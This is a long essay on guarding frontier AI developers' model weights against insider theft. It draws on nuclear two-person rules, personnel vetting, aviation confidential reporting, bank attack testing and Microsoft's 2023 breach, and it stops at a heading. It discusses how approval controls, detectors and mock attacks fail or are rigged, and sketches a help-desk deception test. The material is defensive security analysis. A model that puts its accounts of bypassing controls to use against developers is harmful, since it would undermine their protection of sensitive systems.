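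Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 500 come from a rival country. Two of those 500 are spies, and so is one of the other 4,500. The rate of spying is 18 times higher among the 500, a much greater difference than anyone has shown to exist. Even so, 99.6% of them are innocent, and a company that watches only them will miss one of the three spies.

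Extra checks on Saudi employees at Twitter would not have caught Ahmad Abouammo, who was an American citizen. In 2022 a jury convicted the former employee of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Suspicion can even help the foreign government. If police visit an engineer's parents and demand that she copy a file, the company needs her to report the demand immediately. She is less likely to do so if she expects to lose her access or her job.

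Vetting by role avoids some of these problems. INSAG-24 makes managers responsible for the integrity of any staff whose actions could affect safety or security, whatever their background. At an AI developer, this could mean that everyone who can copy the model weights goes through the same checks, wherever they were born, while people who design the company's website do not. The company should also repeat the checks, because an employee may get into debt or receive threats long after she was hired. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that helps others detect insider threats and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told the Wall Street Journal that checking someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time.

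Vetting by role can still be unfair, because questions about foreign relatives will affect foreign-born employees more than others even if everyone has to answer them. A company can reduce the harm by treating a relative abroad as a reason to offer help rather than as grounds for refusal, and by letting employees challenge a decision. Its checks will also be weaker than those at a nuclear plant, where INSAG expects the state to help establish who is trustworthy. If fewer people had access to the weights, fewer employees of any nationality would have to go through vetting.

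## Practices proposed from nuclear security

Nuclear operators have treated their own staff as a possible threat for decades. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Operators therefore require two people for sensitive actions, keep checking staff after hiring them, and design their defences against an attacker that the state defines. To prevent accidents, they also inspect one another's plants. Proposals for better security at AI developers include some of these practices and measures similar to others.

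### Two people for every sensitive action

Nuclear facilities apply the two-person rule to actions such as opening a vault of highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020), both people need a clear view of each other and of the material, and each must know the job well enough to recognise a wrong move and report it in time. The IAEA also advises managers to rotate the pairs, because old friends tend to stop watching each other.

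Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed a similar rule for AI developers, called "two-party control". Nobody would have permanent access to the most important systems. An engineer who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. By May 2025 Anthropic had software that enforced this for its model weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

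Suppose two people review each access request, and each independently misses a bad request 10% of the time. The chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, but this depends on the second reviewer reading the request.

| What the second reviewer does | Chance that a bad request gets through |
|---|---|
| Reads every request | 1% |
| Approves half of them without reading | 5.5% |
| Approves whatever the first reviewer approved | 10% |

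The first reviewer may also become less careful. If each reviewer misses 32% of bad requests because they are relying on the other to catch them, the pair does no better than one careful person.

The calculation also assumes that both reviewers are judging someone else's request. Under two-party control, one party makes the request and the other approves it. A dishonest employee making a request therefore has to get past only one reviewer, and succeeds 10% of the time. The same is true of a thief who has taken over an employee's account and login key. To reach 1%, the company would need two approvers besides the person making the request.

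Even two careful people may not act independently. The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers cooperated. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis whose captain and political officer both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Both men were under the same bombardment, and neither knew whether war had started. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

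The analogy with a vault is weakest in what the second person can see. In a vault, she would notice a colleague taking uranium, but at an AI developer she may see only a request for access and the reason for it. The weights could be stolen before anyone reviews what the engineer did. A company can reduce this risk by approving a specific operation instead of an hour of general access.

Researchers also use weights far more often than most nuclear plants open their vaults, and someone who approves forty requests a week will soon do it by reflex. AI could do some of the reviewing. In 2025 Anthropic was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. However, if one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, they may share the same blind spot, and multiplying their error rates would then understate the chance of a flaw getting through.

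### The dispute over eight zeros

American missile crews also worked under a two-person rule, and the disputed history of their launch codes is a warning about both the rule and the locks meant to support it. According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, including as a launch control officer. He claimed that the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, and that the Air Force had worried more about launch delays than about unauthorised launches.

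The military told Congress that a launch code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relays a story in Foreign Policy.

Blair (2015) responded with extracts from official documents. Under a manual that took effect in June 1973, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. Blair added that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the zeros also stayed in place during the launch procedure. According to an official history he quoted from the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the command set out in 1977 to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it in their launch order.

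The history is his best evidence, because the command's removal of a code implies that one existed. But the passage doesn't say that the code was eight zeros. The manual also mentions a "secure code" that became available when a crew member turned a switch, so the zeros may only have been the position of the dials. In that case, each side could be partly right. Either way, the crew could unlock the missiles without a code from anyone else, so the difference would have mattered little in practice.

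Blair attributed the change to cost-cutting. The command wanted fewer crews, who would have to work more often, so it planned to let one crew member nap while the other stayed awake, even though the two-person rule required each to watch the other. Blair wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, crew members had already stopped watching each other as the rule required, and the new lock made up for that.

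An AI developer that finds its approvers are not reading requests could likewise reduce what an approval permits, rather than send another reminder. For instance, an approval could let the engineer run experiments on the weights but not copy them.

### Checks that continue after hiring

Bunn and Sagan warn managers against assuming that serious insider threats occur only in other organisations. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal. Intelligence agencies and nuclear operators choose their staff carefully and praise their loyalty, which can lead managers to take that loyalty for granted. Frontier AI developers are probably more like the agencies and nuclear operators, since they recruit from a small elite and many employees believe in the company's mission.

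One of their cases is the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In 1984, after she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused for political reasons, and two of them killed her. The case gives little reason to judge staff by their origins, but it does show the danger of trusting guards out of affection, because one of the killers was her personal favourite. Similarly, the guard who killed the Afghan politician Ahmed Wali Karzai in 2011 had worked with the family for seven years.

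Bunn and Sagan also argue that background checks don't solve the problem. Checks often miss warning signs, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. People can also change after they are hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. No check can stop an honest employee from giving in if somebody kidnaps her family.

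Nuclear organisations repeat their checks on staff in sensitive posts, a practice the American military calls a personnel reliability programme. The IAEA recommends looking for debts, grievances, addiction, psychiatric problems and anything else that might motivate an employee to do harm or expose her to blackmail. The checks can draw on criminal and financial records, social media, medical records and colleagues' observations. Network administrators should face more frequent and thorough checks than human resources staff. If an employee's circumstances change, the operator can reduce her access until it has reassessed her, and it can offer her help.

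Such programmes have sometimes failed badly. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and spoke openly of holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported it. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* describes a worker with clearance for the vital areas of a Belgian reactor who left to fight for Islamic State. According to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, the US Air Force discovered in 2014 that 34 missile launch officers had cheated on their monthly exams, and it eventually decertified 92.

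Colleagues often notice warning signs before an insider attacks. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or coworker, and 92% of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or dismissal. However, these figures cover only saboteurs, and many harmless employees also worry a coworker or lose a promotion.

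Suppose a developer checks 500 people a year, one of whom is a spy. The check catches a spy 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag about 25 innocent people and probably the spy, so the developer should treat a flag as a reason to talk to the person, not as evidence of guilt.

Proposals for AI developers have tended to be less demanding than nuclear practice. Ladish and Heim, for example, recommended background checks. A nuclear-style programme would keep checking anyone who can copy the weights, change the access rules or administer the network. Someone other than the employee's manager would have to handle the results, especially medical and financial ones.

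In May 2025 Anthropic adopted ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale, which covers "basic" insiders but leaves "sophisticated" ones out of scope. Sophisticated insiders include anyone who has standing access to systems that process the model weights, or who can request temporary access. Nuclear operators check people in comparable posts most closely. Anthropic said it would strengthen these protections as it prepared for higher levels.

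Continuing checks would be a heavy burden on AI researchers, who would have to tell their employer about debts, illnesses and relationships, as far as privacy law allows the employer to ask. A reactor engineer who dislikes these questions will face the same ones at other plants, but a sought-after AI researcher can join a competitor that doesn't ask them. The first developer to adopt strict checks may therefore lose staff unless others follow. The checks could also defeat their own purpose, because an engineer who expects to lose her project over gambling debts will hide them, and a blackmailer can then use the secret.

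Some of the remedies are much less intrusive. Bunn and Sagan recommend acting on complaints, thanking people for good work and dealing with bullying bosses. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material. But an AI developer would have other reasons to take these steps.

No programme of this kind deals well with departures. When a nuclear worker leaves, the operator can cancel her badge and change the codes she knew. But a researcher who leaves an AI developer still remembers how its models work, and a competitor may hire her partly for that knowledge.

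### A defined attacker and mock attacks

A nuclear plant cannot defend itself against every possible attacker, so the state tells it which ones to prepare for. The state's description, called the design basis threat, covers the outsiders and insiders who might steal material or sabotage the plant. The operator must design and test its defences against them.

Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to show that they keep risks below a set threshold, just as American reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. A developer could hardly estimate such a frequency for theft, because thieves adapt. It could more plausibly show that its defences stop a particular kind of attacker.

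RAND's five attacker classes could serve as a starting point for a design basis threat, and Anthropic has already published something close to one. Its ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups that have comparable resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A more capable model might, so the exclusion has to be justified again for each new model.

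The more important difference is who decides which attackers the defences must stop. A state can use secret intelligence to define the threat and can require a nuclear plant to defend against it. A company that defines the threat itself may be tempted to include only attackers it can already stop. To copy the nuclear practice properly, a government would have to give AI developers a confidential description of the threat and check their defences against it.

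Passing an assessment based on a defined attacker can also give a plant's managers false confidence, because a real thief will look for a route the designers never considered. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, guarded the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. Medical isotope production in a neighbouring building set off the American detector on Thursdays, so staff switched it off that day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every insider knew that a theft would be harder to detect on a Thursday.

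Many nuclear operators plan for only one insider at a time, but Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders. They also cite a finding that guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. An AI developer should therefore also plan for two employees working together, one of them on the security team. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia inside the FBI, searched its database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. A security engineer who can read the company's monitoring logs could similarly check whether they were under suspicion.

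Mock attacks are meant to reveal such weaknesses, but people can cheat on them. Years before the break-in at Y-12, managers at its guard contractor gave officers details of the tests up to three weeks early. Several participants said the defenders had also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag equipment so hits would not register. The guards received ratings of "outstanding", and these exercises brought $2.2 million in bonuses.

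AI developers can probably run realistic tests more easily than nuclear sites can. A surprise raid on armed guards could get someone killed, but a tester can try to steal a dummy file the size of the model weights at any time without endangering anyone. Anthropic uses simulated attacks, hires outside testers and pays people who report flaws. A company should reward employees when a test finds a weakness, because a bonus for passing gives them a reason to rig the test, as at Y-12.

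The description of the attacker would also need frequent revision, because criminals who cannot break into a network today may be able to once they have better AI. The protection a fence gives against ten armed men, by comparison, probably changes little from one year to the next.

### Inspection by other operators

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, watch how people work and report to the plant's management. The reports are private, which makes it easier to be frank. When something goes wrong at a plant, its operator analyses the cause and shares the lessons through INPO, which checks whether other plants have applied them.

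INPO deals with accidents. In 2014 Bunn and Sagan wrote that "nothing remotely resembling this approach" existed in nuclear security, and they urged countries to create it as far as secrecy allowed. The IAEA's 2020 guide recommends a partial version, in which national authorities collect information about insider incidents and share it with authorised international agencies where appropriate. An INPO for AI security would therefore borrow a method from nuclear safety that has no track record against theft.

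AI developers have so far made more progress on sharing information than on inspecting one another. In 2023 Anthropic suggested treating frontier AI like financial services and other critical infrastructure, so that companies and government agencies could exchange more security information. The Frontier Model Forum now has an information-sharing agreement. Neither the proposal nor the agreement lets one developer's staff examine another's security.

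*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a tougher alternative, in which an international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers' models, information security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes could force a company to act, which its peers can't. But an engineer may tell a fellow specialist about a weakness that she would hide from someone with the power to stop her project.

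A peer review of a developer might last two weeks. The reviewers would examine who can access the model weights, which exceptions managers have granted and what happened after recent incidents, then report their findings to the chief executive and board. They would not need to see the training methods, but they would work for competitors, and an algorithmic insight may be short enough to memorise from a whiteboard. To reduce this risk, the developer could insist on reviewers who are security specialists rather than AI researchers, or who have recently retired.

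Competition also makes frankness harder. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, so operators have a strong interest in one another's safety. A breach at an AI developer might just send its customers to a rival. AI developers still have some interest in one another's security, because thieves are likely to start with the least secure company.

Sharing accounts of breaches could be useful even without inspections. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which nuclear security experts from 18 countries named incidents far more often than anything else as a major reason for recent policy changes.

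### Where nuclear plants and AI developers differ

Nuclear material is physical, so operators can weigh it and keep a record of every container. If two kilograms are missing, they may notice at the next inventory, though the IAEA warns that an insider can steal material over time in amounts too small for the instruments to detect. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory will not show the theft.

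Scholefield and colleagues repeat the argument that computing power is convenient to regulate because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But counting a company's chips would not show whether someone had copied a file.

The nearest substitute for weighing is to measure how much data leaves the developer's systems. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out. If a model takes up one terabyte, copying it takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but about 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, which gives the security team a chance to notice. The limit does not protect algorithmic insights.

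Nuclear plants also change slowly. Their staff follow written procedures for recurring tasks, and the IAEA points out that this makes unusual actions easier to spot. Researchers at an AI developer try something new every week, so an odd request for data may just be part of a new experiment. New work also creates pressure for exceptions to security controls. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the improvements it still had to make. Outdated rules accumulate too, even in nuclear organisations. Bunn and Sagan quote one security expert's estimate that at least 30% of the rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful, and they recommend searching for such rules regularly. A fast-changing AI developer would have to do this more often than a power station.

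Securing uranium does a lot to prevent people from building a bomb, because few can make a substitute. AI capabilities, however, spread even if nobody steals a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* lists published research, open-weight models and unauthorised distillation as routes that no single developer controls. Nuclear-style protection of a model therefore becomes less valuable as others develop similar capabilities.

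AI developers face more competitive pressure than nuclear plant operators, who do not race one another to build a new reactor design every few months. Nuclear operators also have reasons to compromise on security. They feel pressure to keep producing, and Bunn and Sagan describe guards who patrolled without ammunition, apparently because their managers feared an accidental shot. But an AI developer that spends a week on security may see a competitor release a better model, whereas a plant that shuts down for a week loses only that week's revenue. Developers are therefore more likely to keep up practices that take little time, such as requiring a second approval to copy model weights, than practices that slow every experiment, unless their competitors have to accept the same delay.

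## Practices proposed from aviation, finance, defence contracting and software

Airlines, banks and software companies face more competitive pressure than nuclear plants do, so their practices may suit AI developers better. Defence contractors are a special case, because the government vets their staff and warns them about foreign spies.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told its company, but airlines then had no system for sharing such reports (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

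The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. It expected people to report more if their names stayed secret, so it asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who notices a hazard.

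Each form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes identifying details from the report. Two specialists read every report within three days so that NASA can quickly warn those able to fix an urgent hazard. Anyone can search the ASRS database, but it contains fewer than 20% of reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

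The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- They broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that they were unfit for the job.
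- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

ASRS does not cover accidents or crimes (NASA's examples of crimes are hijacking, bomb threats and drug running). If someone reports a crime anyway, NASA forwards the report to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name still on it. It forwards accident reports, also with names, to the FAA and the accident investigators. Hooey, who directed the system, stresses that ASRS is not for whistleblowing or holding people to account; its analysts want to know why something happened rather than who did it.

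### Just culture when the reporter might be a spy

The ASRS waiver is an example of just culture, a policy under which people can report honest mistakes without punishment while reckless or deliberate acts still have consequences. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) applies the same idea to European aviation. It protects staff whose actions were reasonable for their experience and training, but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body* explains that the protection also covers people named in a report, and that staff can complain to a special body if an employer ignores this protection.

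One reason for this approach comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in (cited in Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). If engineers at an AI developer keep publishing access keys by accident because the software makes it easy, firing them won't stop the next engineer from doing it.

The limits of honest error are hard to define. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a student thesis, concluded that Europe could not realistically agree on one boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In security this is harder still, because a spy will try to make a deliberate act look like an accident. She might copy part of a model to an unprotected server, wait for an accomplice to collect it, and then report the copying as a careless mistake.

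A company can promise not to punish honest mistakes and still investigate them. Every report of exposed model weights should lead to the same check of the logs, whoever files it, so that the check does not imply distrust. If the logs show that a stranger downloaded the weights within minutes, and that the engineer who exposed them made a similar mistake the previous spring, the security team has a reason to look further.

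A spy also has little to gain from such a policy, because her report would draw attention to the theft while the logs still exist. Suppose staff make 1,000 reports a year and one comes from a spy. If the company treats every reporter as a suspect and half the honest ones stop reporting, it loses about 500 warnings to catch one person. Some of those warnings might have exposed other attackers.

Coercion is harder to handle. An engineer who hands over a file because someone has threatened her family has broken the rules on purpose, so aviation's version of just culture would not protect her. The company can still promise to support anyone who reports a threat before giving in, and to be lenient with those who confess afterwards, but it cannot promise that prosecutors will be lenient.

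Other parts of ASRS would not work for security. Ten days is far too long to wait for news of a leaked key, and the security team has to know whose account to lock. A developer could still remove names before sharing the lessons with other staff. Sharing them anonymously across the industry would be difficult, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a report described. A public database would also show attackers which weaknesses are common.

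Pilots have an additional reason to report hazards because their own physical safety is at stake, which is not true for an AI researcher who notices a misplaced file.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing, one of aviation's most important companies, failed to learn from its mistakes, despite the industry's reputation for doing so. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

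A US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. It cited a 2016 internal survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

ASRS was more than 40 years old by then, and pilots were using it. After the first crash, one pilot filed a report calling the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". But a system for collecting pilots' reports could not make Boeing's managers welcome bad news from their own engineers.

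Boeing's problems also outlasted the settlement. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The next month, experts convened by the FAA found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. An AI developer could likewise adopt aviation's reporting forms and still have employees who are afraid to use them.

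### Attack tests on banks' live systems

Banks in the UK and EU let outside testers attack the live systems that serve customers. The Bank of England launched its scheme for these tests, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. EU law has since made such tests compulsory for the most important financial companies.

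A CBEST test starts with the services the financial system could not do without, such as payments. A specialist company studies who might want to attack the bank being tested, how they usually work and what they could find out about the bank. A team of testers then imitates those attackers. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards the bank tells its regulator how it will fix the weaknesses. TIBER-EU works in much the same way. Its attack phase usually lasts about three months, after which the testers and the defenders review the attack together.

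A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail grade, so a bank has less reason to rig it than Y-12's guards had when their bonuses depended on the result. Such tests also reveal staff habits. The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST results describe faulty equipment, but also passwords kept in unprotected places and staff who fell for the testers' deceptions.

At an AI developer, a tester might phone the help desk posing as a researcher who has lost her login key while travelling. If the help desk resets the account, the tester could use it to request access to model weights for a plausible experiment. One alert employee could stop the attempt at either step. The company would learn whether anyone did, and how long it took someone to tell the security team.

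An AI developer that chooses who tests its security and what they target can leave out the attack it fears most. Financial regulators reduce this problem by helping to plan the tests and seeing the results. No regulator plays quite this role for AI developers, so a company would have to give a similar one to someone else, such as a board committee.

A mistake while testing live systems could interrupt a training run that costs millions of dollars a week, though the control group can call off the attack. Testers may also memorise algorithmic insights, which they cannot delete afterwards as they could copies of a bank's customer records.

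### Sharing warnings with competitors

In 1999, American financial companies founded FS-ISAC, an organisation for sharing information about attacks. Members can submit warnings anonymously, and a colour code shows how widely recipients may share each one. Banks take part because criminals who find an attack that works on one bank tend to try it on others. A useful warning may contain only the address of a malicious server or the text of a fake email, so it doesn't have to reveal much about the bank that sends it.

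Suppose an attacker tries the same trick on six AI developers in turn, with a 20% chance of fooling each one. The chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If the first target warns the others, whether or not it was fooled, and this halves their risk, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 53%. Even with the warning, each developer still needs good defences of its own.

AI developers have started to exchange such warnings. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had joined a voluntary information-sharing agreement. They use a private channel to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models and agents, including those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Meserole wants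 such channels to favour a few useful warnings over a large volume of technical detail.

He did not say in his testimony how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether any stopped an attack. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and China's DeepSeek, are not part of the six members' agreement, so they may receive no warning about a thief who targets them instead.

The law is another obstacle. Competition authorities worry that rivals who meet to discuss security might also coordinate their prices or release dates, and export controls restrict which technical details companies may share with foreigners. Meserole asked for clear guidance on both, especially for sharing information about hostile distillation. He also wanted to know when the government might have to publish what companies tell it voluntarily.

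Banks have had more help with sharing information about threats. A 2015 US law gave companies some antitrust protection when they shared signs of a cyberattack with each other, although Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. AI companies could use that protection too, but it probably does not cover sharing a discovery that a model can help design a pathogen.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader exchange in which developers would also report near misses and describe security procedures that had failed or that they had never adopted. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to the government. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is difficult because security reports and training details overlap. For example,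 a description of how someone stole a training method may have to explain part of the method.

### Personnel rules for defence contractors

Since 2016, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual has required American companies that handle classified information to run an insider-threat programme. Each company appoints a senior official to run it, combines warning signs from departments such as personnel and security, trains cleared staff to recognise those signs, and monitors staff activity on classified computer systems.

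Contractors must also report suspicious contacts, even if the employee revealed nothing. These include any attempt, by a person of any nationality, to get classified information without authorisation or to compromise a cleared employee. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency collects the reports, so it can notice when the same "recruiter" has approached engineers at several companies. It also publishes warnings about the methods that foreign spies use.

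An AI developer could adopt this duty to report suspicious contacts now, but it would need to define "suspicious" narrowly. AI researchers routinely correspond with foreign colleagues, and reporting every conversation would overwhelm the security team with harmless ones. It would make more sense to ask researchers to report anyone who wants unpublished details, offers money for a vague consulting job or asks to keep the contact secret.

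Security clearances are much harder for AI developers to adopt. A clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information, and it involves a long questionnaire, an investigation and continuing checks. A company can request clearances only if it has a classified contract or a similar reason for its staff to see the government's secrets. Having valuable secrets of its own is not enough, and most foreign citizens are not eligible. Some AI developers do classified work and employ cleared people, but permission to copy the company's model weights doesn't depend on those clearances.

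| Practice | Can an AI developer adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| Insider-threat programme with a senior official in charge | Yes, within the limits of privacy and employment law |
| Duty to report suspicious contacts | Yes, though it needs outside help to connect reports from several companies |
| Regular training on how spies recruit people | Yes, though government warnings would make it more realistic |
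| Checks on criminal records and debts | Partly, usually with the employee's consent and without access to intelligence files |
| Lie detector tests | Rarely, because US law forbids most private employers from using them |
| Security clearances | No |

The missing practices may matter less than they seem to. Harold Martin held clearances while he worked for a series of contractors to American intelligence agencies, and he took classified documents home for about twenty years. The FBI arrested him in 2016, and a court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019. An AI developer may benefit more from having someone who asks why a colleague is taking work home than from adding another formal check of trustworthiness.

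### The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) considered cybersecurity an especially rich source of lessons for AI developers. The paper also found that the voluntary promises leading AI companies made in July 2023 left room for further commitments, including to governance practices that support a culture of risk management. Microsoft's effort to build such a culture is the closest precedent, because the company employs many software engineers, competes to release new features, and had to respond to a public finding that its security culture was bad.

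In May 2023 hackers began reading government officials' email through Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They compromised the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a group it links to the Chinese government. The Board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks.

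Exchange Online opens a mailbox to anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys and used it to sign their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand until this caused a large outage in 2021, then stopped replacing them without having an automated system ready. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too.

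The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a detailed log the department had paid extra for. The alert had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway, unlike the officer who silenced an alarm at Y-12. Microsoft then examined 46 theories about how the hackers got the key, but still did not know the answer when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

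The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and gave seven reasons:

- Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors.
- A customer, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion.
- Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.
- Microsoft let a laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network without noticing that hackers had compromised it.
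- It took months to correct false public statements.
- Russian hackers got into its systems soon afterwards.
- Its products are so important that it should meet the highest standards.

Some of these reasons are better evidence of a bad culture than others. The importance of Microsoft's products raises the standard it should meet, but doesn't show how its staff behaved. The comparison with other companies depends on what those companies told the Board about themselves. Google, for instance, said it recorded tokens in a database where possible, so that it could recognise forgeries.

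The old signing key is much stronger evidence by the two-question test for breaches. Microsoft had a suitable control, replacing its keys, but stopped using it to avoid another outage. The Russian intrusion also fits, because according to Microsoft the hackers guessed the password of an old test account without multi-factor authentication, a control the company sold to its own customers.

Microsoft's slowness to correct a blog post may be the clearest sign of its priorities, because correcting a web page takes no new technology. The post, published in September 2023, said that the key had probably leaked in a file recording a system crash. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence the file contained the key, and in November it told the Board that the post was inaccurate. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft argued that the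 errors were "not material" and said it would decide whether to update the post after finishing its investigation. The Board disagreed, because customers who read the post would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause. The Board acknowledged that Microsoft had cooperated fully with the review.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported, and expanded it in 2024. In a memo that May, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees that if security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security." Bill Gates had sent the whole company much the same message in 2002, and the Board thought Microsoft had drifted away from it. This time the company also changed how it pays and evaluates employees.

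THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reports that every Microsoft employee now has to set a security priority as part of their performance review. From July 2024, a third of the individual part of top executives' bonuses depended on their security work, Microsoft's president told Congress. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the breaches, and it was cut by about half. His total pay still rose to $79 million that year, mostly in shares, so the cut was largely symbolic.

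Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions and main security functions. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, they report directly to the company's security chief and together form a council responsible for Microsoft's overall cyber risk. A deputy can therefore object to a product team's plan without that team's boss's permission. By April 2025 senior leaders were reviewing progress every two weeks and the board of directors every quarter. CIO Dive reported that the company had given 22,000 product developers a toolkit for designing secure software.

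Less than three weeks after Nadella's memo, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly takes pictures of a user's screen so the user can search them later. Security researchers found that a thief could easily read the stored pictures and text. Microsoft postponed the feature in June 2024 and released a more secure version the following year. The memo had apparently not yet changed how teams planned products, but the delay suggests that leaders took it seriously once outsiders complained.

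### Whether the culture changed

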